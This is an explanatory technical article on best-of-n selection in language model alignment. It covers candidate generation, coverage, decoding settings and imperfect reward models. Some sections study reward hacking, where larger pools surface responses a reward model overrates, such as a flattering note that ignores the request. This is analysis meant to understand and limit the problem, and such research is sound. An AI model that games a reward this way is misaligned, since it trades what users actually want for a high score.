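# Candidate generation for best-of-n selection in language model alignment

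## How best-of-n selection works and where its candidates come from

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model generates n responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. It is an alignment method, meaning that it aims to make a model's outputs match what people want. Most alignment methods retrain the model, but best-of-n selection instead uses extra computation on each prompt. Because it can only choose among the responses it has, its results depend on how those responses are generated as well as how they are scored.

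### From a prompt to a selected response

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

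P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A language model is a probability distribution over complete responses to a prompt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call this distribution the base policy. Running the model twice on the same prompt usually gives two different responses, and a setting called temperature controls how much they tend to differ. At temperature zero, the computer always picks the most probable next token, so all n responses would be the same and there would be nothing to select.

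Ideally the scores would be the true reward: how good a response really is by the standard that matters, such as the correctness of a proof or the helpfulness of an answer. Nobody can usually observe this at the moment of selection, so a reward model, which is a trained estimate of the true reward, does the scoring. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs from comparisons. They showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then took a language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusted the whole to reduce this loss over many pairs:

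loss = −log σ(score of the preferred summary − score of the other), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is small when the preferred summary scores well above the other and large when it scores below it. After this training, the difference between two responses' scores estimates the log odds that a person would prefer the first to the second. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1.1 means a 75% chance that they would prefer the first.

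The comparisons are noisy. In the summarisation project, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a numerical true reward exists where the only evidence is comparisons. Best-of-n selection does not need one, since it uses only the order of the scores, and doubling every score would not change which candidate it selects.

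Suppose someone asks for a short note to a neighbour whose dog barks at night, and n is 4. The candidates and scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| A: "Your dog barks all night. Do something about it." | 0.2 |
| B: A friendly note that gives the hours of the barking and suggests a chat at the weekend | 1.4 |
| C: A full-page letter quoting the local noise rules | −0.7 |
| D: "Hello. Your dog barks all night. Please do something about it." | 0.3 |

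The computer runs the language model four times on the same prompt, each time independently. The reward model scores each note together with the prompt, and the computer returns the highest-scoring note, B, and discards the rest. B scores 1.1 higher than D, so the reward model estimates that three in four people would prefer B to D.

### Early and present uses

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n selection partly to test whether people would judge the chosen summaries to be better as the pool of candidates grew. When they selected by ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they selected by a reward model. But reward models are limited by reward hacking, which means selecting responses that score high on the reward model but are poor by the true reward.

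A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied the method to web question answering in *WebGPT*. They had fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. For each question, they drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When reinforcement learning against the same reward model was used instead, which changes the model's weights, they preferred the resulting answers 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest as one explanation that the web is unpredictable, and many attempts visit many more sites than one.

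Sriraman and Block describe best-of-n selection as widely used for answering users, with a system sampling several outputs in parallel and returning one. Developers also use it to build training data, often under the name rejection sampling. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they generate several completions for each training prompt, rank them with a reward model, and fine-tune the original model on the top ones. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025) that Meta did something similar with Llama 2. Developers do this in large part to save computation, because a model that has learned to imitate its own selected responses needs to generate only one response per prompt. Generating n responses takes about n times as much computation, which *Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026) treats as too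 inefficient for practical applications.

### What the best score in a pool depends on

Best-of-n generates a pool of n candidate responses, then selects one of them. Suppose the best possible note to the neighbour gives the hours, admits that the walls are thin and offers to walk the dog on Thursdays. If the language model did not write that note, no selector can return it. Replacing the reward model with the true reward would guarantee only the best note in the pool. From a pool of A, C and D, even a perfect selector would return something curt or pompous. Researchers therefore ask about coverage, which is how much probability the source of the candidates gives to desirable responses.

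A short calculation shows how good the best candidate is likely to be. Let F(s) be the probability that a single candidate scores s or less. The best of n scores s or less only if every candidate does, and for independent candidates that probability is

P(best ≤ s) = F(s)^n

If one response in ten exceeds a score s, then F(s) = 0.9, and the chance that at least one of n independent candidates exceeds s is 1 − 0.9^n. That is 34% for 4 candidates and 81% for 16. If the candidates are independent but come from different distributions F₁, …, Fₙ, the chance that none exceeds s is F₁(s) × … × Fₙ(s) instead of F(s)^n.

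Where F has a density f, the average score of the best candidate, over many repetitions, is

E[best] = ∫ s · n · F(s)^(n−1) · f(s) ds

For normally distributed scores this equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral for the multiple, and evaluating it numerically yields these values:

| n | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
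|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 4 raises the expected best score by a full standard deviation, and adding twelve more raises it by about another three quarters of one. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives an upper limit of √(2 log n) standard deviations on the expected gain over a single candidate, which holds even when the scores are not independent. Doubling that limit requires raising n to its fourth power, for example from 4 to 256.

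Real scores may not follow a normal curve. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) found that the rewards of sampled responses looked like a mixture of several normal curves. The multiples in the table are therefore approximate, and the formula with F(s)^n gives the exact result.

Raising every candidate's score by half a point raises the best score by half a point. Spread is scaled by the multiple, so it matters more as n grows. For a single draw, a source whose average is half a standard deviation below the base policy's and whose spread is one and a half times as wide is the worse choice. At n = 4 the two are almost level, with an expected best score of 1.03 for the base policy and 1.04 for the wider source. At n = 16 the wider source leads by 2.15 to 1.77. A method that makes the typical candidate worse can therefore make the selected one better, provided that the extra spread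 extends to higher scores and the scores can be trusted.

Selection also gains less when the candidates are similar. Notes A and D have the same content, so any flaw in one is also in the other. In *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering*, Tran Ho Khanh, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that similar solutions to mathematical problems repeat the same error. Suppose that half the variance in the scores comes from a component that all candidates share, such as an opening paragraph, and the other half is individual. The shared component raises or lowers all the scores together, so selection can exploit only the individual half. The best of sixteen such candidates has an expected score 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, roughly the same as the best of six independent candidates.

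Responses can also look alike and still be statistically independent. If a model nearly always writes the same thing, separate runs are independent draws from a narrow distribution. The formula already accounts for this similarity through the small spread.

### Ways of producing the candidates

The proposal distribution is the distribution from which the candidates are sampled. In the simplest version of best-of-n selection, it is the base policy, and candidates differ only because of random sampling. Huang and colleagues and Beirami and colleagues analyse this version. Its weakness in practice is that answers to the same prompt often fall into a single cluster, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. They suspect that training aimed at one correct answer is partly responsible.

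Their remedy is to vary the prompt. One run might assign the model a role, another might add advice on method, and a third might rephrase the question. The selector still judges every answer by the original question. However, changing the prompt does not guarantee a different answer. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) cites evidence that models often respond similarly even to prompts that researchers varied by demographic group to draw out distinct perspectives.

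Candidates can also come from changing part of a finished response. Faria and Smith keep a response up to a random position and have the model generate the rest again. Their procedure accepts or rejects each new version rather than simply returning the highest scorer, but the same step could supply candidates for best-of-n selection. The new response shares its opening with the old one, so their scores will tend to be correlated.

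Another approach alters the model's internal state, the long lists of numbers (activations) that the network computes on its way to each next token. Tran Ho Khanh and colleagues generate N responses side by side and pause at intervals. At each pause they take the current activation vector of every unfinished response and add a steering vector to it, which they choose so as to push the N vectors apart. If H holds the activation vectors as columns and V the steering vectors, they maximise

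log det[I + (H + V)ᵀ(H + V)]

under a limit on the length of each steering vector, because too strong a push can erase the information that the activations carry and ruin the text. Up to the logarithm, this quantity is the sum of the squared volumes spanned by every subset of the vectors, which prevents the algorithm from sending one response far away while the others stay bunched together. On mathematical benchmarks the method gave more varied solutions and higher accuracy than ordinary sampling. The accompanying proof covers less ground: with suitable step sizes the algorithm settles at a stationary point of the volume problem, which need not be the maximum. Nothing in it bears on the score of the best candidate, and the researchers concede that varied activations do not necessarily produce varied reasoning.

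The remaining strategy varies the stated preference. Some models accept a preference direction along with the prompt. This is a list of weights that expresses how much the user values attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) form several slight variations of the user's weights, generate one response under each, and select among the responses using the user's original weights.

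Both this method and the partial rewriting of a response obtain related candidates through local perturbations, or small changes, but partial rewriting changes the text while this method changes the preferences. Changing the last sentence of note B produces a text that is almost B. Shifting the user's weights slightly towards brevity makes the model write a new note from the first token, and that note may not share a single sentence with B. Mao and colleagues describe their method as working "purely in the preference space", and their argument requires that the same response score similarly under two neighbouring sets of weights, but not that two responses resemble each other. As a result, edited copies of B have scores that rise and fall together, while notes written separately under neighbouring preferences can be independent draws from slightly different distributions, to which the product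 formula applies.

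## Independent samples scored by the true reward

Suppose the n candidates are independent draws from the base policy and the scorer makes no mistakes, so best-of-n selection always returns the candidate with the highest true reward. Real scorers do make mistakes, but under these assumptions we can calculate how much selection raises the reward and how far it moves the output from what the base policy usually writes. Any remaining weakness must come from the candidates.

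### How often the selected response wins

To compare the selected response with an ordinary one, draw one more response from the base policy. There are now n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. If ties are impossible, each has the same chance of being the best, so the extra draw beats all the others with probability 1/(n + 1). The selected response wins the rest of the time:

win rate = n / (n + 1)

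The win rate is 80% for 4 candidates, 94% for 16 and 98.5% for 64. It depends only on how the responses rank, so it is the same for any distribution of rewards and doesn't measure the size of the improvement. A model whose responses are all nearly equally good has the same win rate as one whose responses vary enormously in quality.

Ties lower the win rate below n/(n + 1). Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a model gives each half the time. With many candidates, the selected answer is almost always right. The single draw it is compared with is also right half the time, and those ties count as half a win, so the win rate approaches 75% as n grows. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate never exceeds n/(n + 1). If different responses always have different rewards, the shortfall is at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two independent draws are the same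 response.

WebGPT's 68% win rate with 64 candidates is far below 98.5%. Errors in the reward model and disagreement among the human judges could both contribute to the gap.

### How far selection moves the output

Researchers usually measure the change in a model's output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the base policy and q is the distribution of selected responses, then

KL(q ‖ p) = the average of log[q(y) / p(y)] over responses y drawn from q

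The divergence of q from p is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q favours responses that p rarely produces. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A small divergence suggests that the model keeps most of its original abilities, so researchers often compare alignment methods by the reward or win rate each achieves at a given divergence.

To calculate it for best-of-n selection, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's responses that it beats. Ranks of single draws are spread evenly, with density 1. The best of n has a rank below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The ratio of the two densities is also n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging its logarithm gives

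KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. The derivation assumes that every response has its own rank, which requires infinitely many responses of negligible probability. A real response with probability 0.5 occupies half the ranking scale. The formula counts the shift from the bottom of that half to the top, even though both ends are the same text and the shift doesn't change the output.

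In the question with two equally likely answers, the best of n is wrong only if all n draws are wrong, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 16, selection has raised the probability of a right answer from 0.5 to almost 1, so the true divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with the formula's 1.84. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, while the formula reaches 4.55 at n = 256 and keeps rising.

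The error is small when repeated responses are rare. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws give the same response. If that probability is one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore usually safe for long responses, but it can be poor for short ones. With the language model Gemma 9B and prompts such as a request for the capital of France, it was already loose at about 20 candidates. Their alternative estimate uses the base policy's probability of the selected response, and it followed the true divergence closely in their examples. They conjecture, with only numerical evidence, that its average never falls below the true value.

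Because the formula never understates the divergence, comparisons that rely on it make best-of-n selection look worse than it is, but the method still compares well. One alternative is to keep drawing until a response reaches a fixed reward threshold. If one draw in sixteen reaches it, this takes 16 draws on average, wins 96.9% of the time and, if there are no ties, has a divergence of 2.77 nats. Best-of-16 wins slightly less often, at 94.1%, but its divergence is only 1.84 nats. If the threshold is lowered until the alternative has the same divergence, the alternative wins only 92% of the time.

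Reinforcement learning can also maximise the expected reward directly, subject to a limit on the divergence. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this approach and best-of-n selection produce increasingly similar distributions, measured by divergence per token, as responses get longer. They assume that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and that the total reward is a sum of contributions from neighbouring stretches of text. Their theorem also requires n to grow exponentially with response length. At a limit of 0.1 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens would need e¹⁰, or about 22,000, candidates. The result gives best-of-n some theoretical support, but it is weak evidence of how well selection from 16 candidates will work.

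### Coverage

The win rate compares the selected response only with others from the same model. It can be 94% while every candidate is bad. To measure what the model fails to produce, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare the base policy with a desired policy, which can be any distribution of responses that one would like to match. Their coverage profile is

Cov(M) = the probability that desired(y) / base(y) ≥ M, for a response y drawn from the desired policy

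where desired(y) and base(y) are the probabilities that the two policies give to y. Over many prompts, it is the average of these probabilities. In other words, Cov(M) is the share of the desired policy's output that the base policy produces at least M times too rarely. A low value means good coverage.

Suppose the desired policy for the note about the barking dog writes the friendly note B half the time and the better note, which offers to walk the dog, the other half. The base policy writes B with probability 0.25 and the better note with probability 0.005. The ratios of the desired policy's probabilities to the base policy's are 2 and 100, so Cov(10) is 0.5, and Cov(M) is zero for any M above 100.

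Chen and colleagues state two results about best-of-n selection with exact scores between 0 and 1. The first is that good coverage is sufficient. If Cov(M) is at most 1/2 and

n ≥ 2M · log(1/ε)

then the expected reward of the selected response falls short of the desired policy's by at most Cov(M) + ε. In the example, taking M just above 100 and ε = 0.05 gives about 600 draws and a shortfall of at most 0.05. Taking M = 10 gives only 60 draws, but the guarantee then allows a shortfall of up to 0.55, which is nearly worthless. More draws help only so far as a larger M brings more of the desired output within reach.

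Chen and colleagues take the proof from a lemma in earlier work. A comparison with another procedure, rejection sampling, shows why the result holds. Go through the n draws and accept each with probability desired(y) / (M × base(y)), or with certainty if that ratio exceeds 1. This corrects the base policy's proportions, so an accepted draw resembles one from the desired policy, except among the responses that Cov(M) counts as too rare. Since those make up at most half the desired output, each draw has at least a 1/(2M) chance of acceptance. The chance that all n fail is at most

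(1 − 1/(2M))ⁿ ≤ e^(−n/(2M)) ≤ ε

Best-of-n selection takes the best of the same n draws, so it does at least as well as taking an accepted one. Rejection sampling can fall short if a desired response is too rare or if every draw is rejected, and the two terms of the guarantee correspond to these two cases.

The other result shows a sense in which coverage is necessary. For any base policy, desired policy and n of at least 2, there is a reward function for which best-of-n selection falls short of the desired policy's expected reward by at least half of Cov(2n). The proof uses a function that gives a reward of 1 to every response whose ratio is at least 2n and 0 to all others. Suppose n is 10 and the desired policy produces such responses 40% of the time. The base policy produces them at most a twentieth as often, or at most 2% of the time. Ten draws then have at most a 20% chance of containing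 one, so the expected reward of the selected response is at most half that of the desired policy.

This reward function favors exactly the responses that the base policy rarely produces. A real user may be less demanding. If note B is good enough for that user, it does not matter that the better note is rare. The result therefore shows that no guarantee can hold for all reward functions when coverage is poor, but it does not show that best-of-n selection will fail on a given task.

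Coverage can also get worse while a model improves by the usual measure. Chen and colleagues trained small language models to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the graphs the desired path followed one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule, but the model could not learn to tell the two kinds apart. The divergence between the desired policy and the model kept falling during training. Coverage improved at first but then deteriorated, because the model used the rarer rule less and less. When n was large, coverage predicted the success of best-of-n selection better than the divergence did. A model from the middle of training, which still used both rules, produced better candidates than the final one. Outside such experiments, the desired policy's probabilities are generally unknown, so nobody can calculate the coverage profile directly.

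### Finding rare responses

When any good response to a prompt will do, the chance of finding one is calculated in the same way as the chance of exceeding a given score. If p is the probability that one draw gives a good response, the chance of at least one good response in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − p).

| Probability of a good response | Chance of at least one in 16 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
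|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, 3/p draws give a 95% chance of including a response that has probability p. Huang and colleagues use the same fact in a proof, where a response with probability 3/n appears among n draws with a probability above 1 − e⁻³. The coverage theorem gives about twice as many draws, around 600 for p = 0.01, because it also covers cases in which half the desired output is unreachable.

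The probability p is defined for a single prompt, and its average over many prompts can be a misleading guide to how many of them best-of-n will solve. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts across a set of prompts. If every prompt has a 1% chance of success, 299 draws per prompt will solve about 95% of them. If the model always solves one prompt in a hundred and never solves the others, 299 draws per prompt will still solve only 1%.

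Independent sampling is hardly practical at p = 0.0001, and with an imperfect reward model, the loss from scoring errors can also grow with n. The alternative is to raise p, for example by changing the prompt or the token sampling method.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

Temperature changes the probabilities of the next token while leaving the model and the prompt alone. If the model gives token v a score s(v), the computer draws it with probability

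q(v) = exp(s(v)/τ) / Σ exp(s(u)/τ)

where τ is the temperature and the sum covers every token u in the vocabulary. With three tokens that score 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4% at τ = 1. Lowering τ to 0.5 makes them 88%, 12% and 0.2%, and raising it to 2 makes them 55%, 33% and 12%. The draws remain independent at any temperature, so the formulas above still apply, but they now come from a different distribution.

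A higher temperature makes unusual responses more likely, but it also makes the typical response worse, because small risks accumulate over a long text. If the chance that each token is a serious mistake rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the share of 500-token responses with at least one such mistake rises from 39% to 78%.

Whether a higher sampling temperature helps depends on n. In an invented example, half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. At a low temperature, the model answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time. At a higher temperature, these rates are 70% and 2%. With a single draw, the low temperature is better, with 45% correct overall against 36%. With 16 draws and exact scoring, the model solves practically all the easy questions at either temperature, but it solves 28% of the hard ones at the higher temperature and only 1.6% at the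 low one. The higher temperature is then better overall, with 64% correct against 51%.

Experiments show the same pattern. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) compared more varied sampling with ordinary sampling from a model trained on human preferences. On difficult problems, some of the more varied settings did worse than ordinary sampling at small n but better at large n. When the temperature was too high, quality fell so much that the varied settings never caught up. Part of the benefit came from avoiding duplicates.

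*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) found that drawing candidates from the best possible mixture of temperatures usually improved results only modestly over a single temperature chosen to suit the number of attempts, K. It measured results by pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. When the only rewards are right and wrong, this equals the success rate of best-of-K selection with exact scoring. Harder questions were less likely to share the same efficient temperatures, though the effect grew only slowly with difficulty. When raising n from 4 to 64, it therefore makes sense to adjust the temperature again, but one temperature is probably enough for all 64 draws.

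Other settings cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities. In the example at τ = 1, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 would each remove the last token. Removing unlikely tokens prevents many errors, but any response that needs a removed token then has zero probability, so no number of draws can produce it.

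*p-less Sampling* (2025) compared several of these rules on a set of science questions. At high temperatures, greater diversity came with lower accuracy. The paper's own cut-off rule, which has no setting to tune, was more accurate than the others at the same level of diversity. However, these figures are for single answers, and a rule that improves the average answer could still remove a rare good answer that a large pool would have contained.

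### The Best-of-K sampler

Temperature and cut-off rules do not adjust for the number of candidates drawn. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sampler, Best-of-K, that does. Despite its name, it only sets the next-token probabilities for drawing K responses, and a separate scorer would still have to pick one.

If a token has probability q, it appears at least once in K independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Extra probability is therefore most useful for tokens that the draws might otherwise miss. With K = 4, raising q from 5% to 10% raises the chance of an appearance from 19% to 34%. Raising it from 70% to 75% makes almost no difference, since the token already appears 99% of the time. At each step the sampler looks for the distribution q that maximises

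Σ q(v)·s(v) − λ·KL(q ‖ p) + λβ·Σ w(v)·[1 − (1 − q(v))^K]

where p is now the model's distribution over next tokens. The first term favours tokens with high scores and the second keeps q close to p. The third rewards coverage, with weights w(v) that stop it from rewarding nonsense. There is no simple formula for the solution, so the computer starts from p and improves it in a few steps. At each step it multiplies every token's probability by a factor that is larger where an increase would help more, then rescales the total to 1.

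Ji and colleagues tested the sampler on two 7-billion-parameter language models. The table gives the mathematics-specialised model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematical problems, at one sampler setting (β = 0.02, λ = 0.2).

| Temperature | Ordinary sampling | Top-k (k = 50) | Best-of-K sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 72.8% | 72.6% |
| 0.25 | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
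| 0.7 | 64.4% | 65.0% | 72.4% |
| 0.9 | 53.0% | 56.2% | 71.6% |

At a temperature of 0.9, the sampler's gain over ordinary sampling is 18.6 percentage points, but lowering the temperature of ordinary sampling could achieve most of that gain. The sampler's best result across its three reported settings was 74.2%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary sampling at its best temperature. On the programming test HumanEval, the sampler raised the same model's accuracy from 32.9% to 52.4% at 0.9, but ordinary sampling reached 56.7% at 0.1, higher than any of the sampler's results. With the general-purpose model, the sampler's best HumanEval result was 74.8%, compared with 72.0% for ordinary sampling.

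Taking five steps per token added little computation, raising the running time on MATH500 from 15.8 to 16.9 seconds. In a separate test at a temperature of 0.7, two steps raised accuracy from 64.4% to 69.6% and five raised it to 73.0%, but further steps brought no improvement.

Ji and colleagues report only plain accuracy, not pass@K or the quality of a response selected from K candidates, so their experiments do not test the sampler's intended use. The gains at high temperatures may also have little to do with coverage. Without the coverage term, the objective is maximized when q(v) is proportional to p(v)·exp(s(v)/λ). At λ = 0.2, one extra point of score multiplies a token's odds by e⁵, or about 150, which has much the same effect as a very low temperature. A few steps in that direction could cancel much of the high temperature, which would explain why accuracy hardly varies across the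 table's last column. Running the sampler without the coverage term would separate the effect of coverage from that of the score.

The expression 1 − (1 − q)^K applies to K draws that continue the same text. Once two responses differ in a word, they continue different texts, so the expression no longer gives the chance that a particular later token appears in one of them. A pool that covers every plausible next word may therefore still lack a good complete response.

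## Independent samples scored by an imperfect reward model

When an imperfect reward model scores the responses, best-of-n selection may return a bad one even if the pool contains a good one. With exact scores, it would fail only if the pool had no good response.

### Why the highest score misleads

A reward model's score equals the true reward plus an error, so choosing the highest score favours responses with large positive errors as well as good ones. Suppose that true rewards and errors are independent and that each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates then has an expected score 2.50 above the mean, but its expected true reward is only 1.25 above the mean, compared with 1.77 if the scores were exact. Sampling more candidates still raises the expected true reward, but by half as much as it raises the expected score.

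Selection becomes harmful when large errors dominate among the highest scores. Suppose the language model occasionally writes a fifth note to the neighbour with the barking dog, and the reward model loves its tone:

| Candidate | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: The curt complaint | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B: The friendly note with the hours of barking | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| C: The page of noise rules | −0.7 | −0.7 |
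| D: The curt complaint with "please" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| E: A charming note that praises the dog and never mentions the barking | 2.1 | −1.0 |

The reward model scores four of the five notes correctly, but the user receives E whenever it is in the pool. If the language model generates E in 1% of draws, E appears in 4% of pools of 4, 47% of pools of 64 and 92% of pools of 256.

A similar example shows the effect on average quality. Suppose 99% of responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true reward of 0 but a score of 1. With probability 0.99ⁿ, none of the n samples is overrated, and the selected response has an average true reward of 0.9 × n/(n + 1). Otherwise, the selected response has a true reward of 0, so the overall average is 0.99ⁿ × 0.9 × n/(n + 1).

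| n | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

This is reward hacking. The reward model is equally accurate in every row, but a larger pool is more likely to include one of the rare responses that the model scores wrongly.

Real models show the same pattern. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 responses from each of three language models to each of 1,319 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K test. They selected among the responses with a small open reward model. The average score of the selected response kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The scores alone therefore cannot show when to stop adding candidates.

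### Regret, scoring error and coverage

Huang and colleagues analyse how much an imperfect reward model costs. They use three quantities, all defined for a single prompt:

regret = expected true reward of the desired policy − expected true reward of the selected response

ε² = the average of (score − true reward)² over responses drawn from the base policy

C = the average of desired(y) / base(y) over responses y drawn from the desired policy

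The coverage coefficient C summarizes the coverage profile in one number, and a low value means good coverage. If the desired policy produces each of two notes half the time, and one note is 2 times as likely under it as under the base policy while the other is 100 times as likely, C is the average of the two ratios, 51. In the example with 1% overrated responses, ε² is 0.01.

A small average error can hide large errors on rare responses. A reward model that is off by 0.5 on one response in a hundred, and right on the rest, has a root-mean-square error ε of only 0.05. For a policy that produces only those rare responses, the error is 0.5 every time. The average size of the error under any policy is at most √(C × ε²), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient. In this example C is 100, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the actual error.

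The same reasoning limits every selection method. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a combination of true reward, reward model and desired policy for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C × ε²)

In the worst case, with C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the regret is at least ¼ × 10 × 0.05 = 0.125, where rewards range from 0 to 1. More computation does not help, because different true rewards can be consistent with the same scores and the same average error. A particular prompt may be much easier.

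For best-of-n selection they also prove an upper bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N is large enough compared with C, then, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

The first term is the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as the desired policy's responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is the loss from reward hacking. Selecting from N candidates makes any response at most N times as likely as before, so it can raise the reward model's average squared error by at most a factor of N.

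With C = 10, ε = 0.001 and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound is 0.29 for 256 candidates, 0.08 for 1,700 and 0.32 for 100,000. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, it exceeds 1 for every N, so it provides no guarantee. The formula is more useful for showing how the two risks trade off than for choosing N.

With the best N, the upper bound on best-of-n's regret is proportional to ε^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, while the general lower bound is proportional to ε. If ε falls to an eighth, so does the lower bound, but the best-of-n bound falls only to a quarter. A better proof could not close this gap, because Huang and colleagues show that for every N there is a problem with good average coverage on which best-of-n selection has a regret of about ε^(2/3). That problem may depend on N, so the result does not rule out good performance when N can be tuned on the problem at hand.

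Best-of-n selection matches the lower bound, up to a logarithm, when the largest ratio of desired(y) to base(y) is close to the average ratio C. This happens when answers are either right or wrong. If the base policy is right 10% of the time, and the desired policy is the base policy restricted to right answers, the ratio is 10 for every right answer, and about 10 × log(1/ε) candidates are enough. For long open-ended responses, the largest ratio can be exponentially larger than C, and the guarantee becomes very weak.

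### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-n selection, N controls both how widely one searches and how strongly one trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to sample from the distribution that maximises

average score − β · ½(C − 1)

where C is now the coverage coefficient of the distribution being chosen. The penalty is a form of the χ² divergence, and it discourages putting a lot of probability on responses that the base policy rarely writes. The solution multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by a weight:

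weight(y) = max{(score(y) − λ) / β, 0}

A response that scores below the threshold λ has no chance, and above it the weight grows in proportion to the excess. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the λ for which their average weight is 1.
3. Go through a second set of N draws, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
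4. Return the first accepted response, or one extra draw if the algorithm accepts none.

In the example with 1% overrated responses, setting β = 0.05 gives λ = 0.61. Overrated responses have a weight of 7.8, so their probability rises from 1% to 7.8% and stays there no matter how large N becomes. The average true reward is 0.74, the same as for best-of-n selection at its best N, but someone who draws 256 candidates by mistake still gets 0.74 instead of 0.07.

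With the ideal β, ε/√C, the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but C and ε are usually unknown. For any fixed β, the guarantee continues to hold as N grows. Performance can still decline with N if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level.

The form of the penalty also affects how many draws rejection sampling needs. The more familiar KL penalty leads to weights that grow exponentially with the score. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, rejection sampling could need around e¹⁰, or 22,000, draws. With the χ² penalty, it needs around 10 draws, multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

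Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per prompt and drew smaller pools from them. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the base policy for the small language model Phi-3-Mini on three tests: GSM8K, the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and the harder mathematics test MATH. The first number in each cell is for InferenceTimePessimism and the second is for best-of-n selection with 8,192 candidates.

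| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

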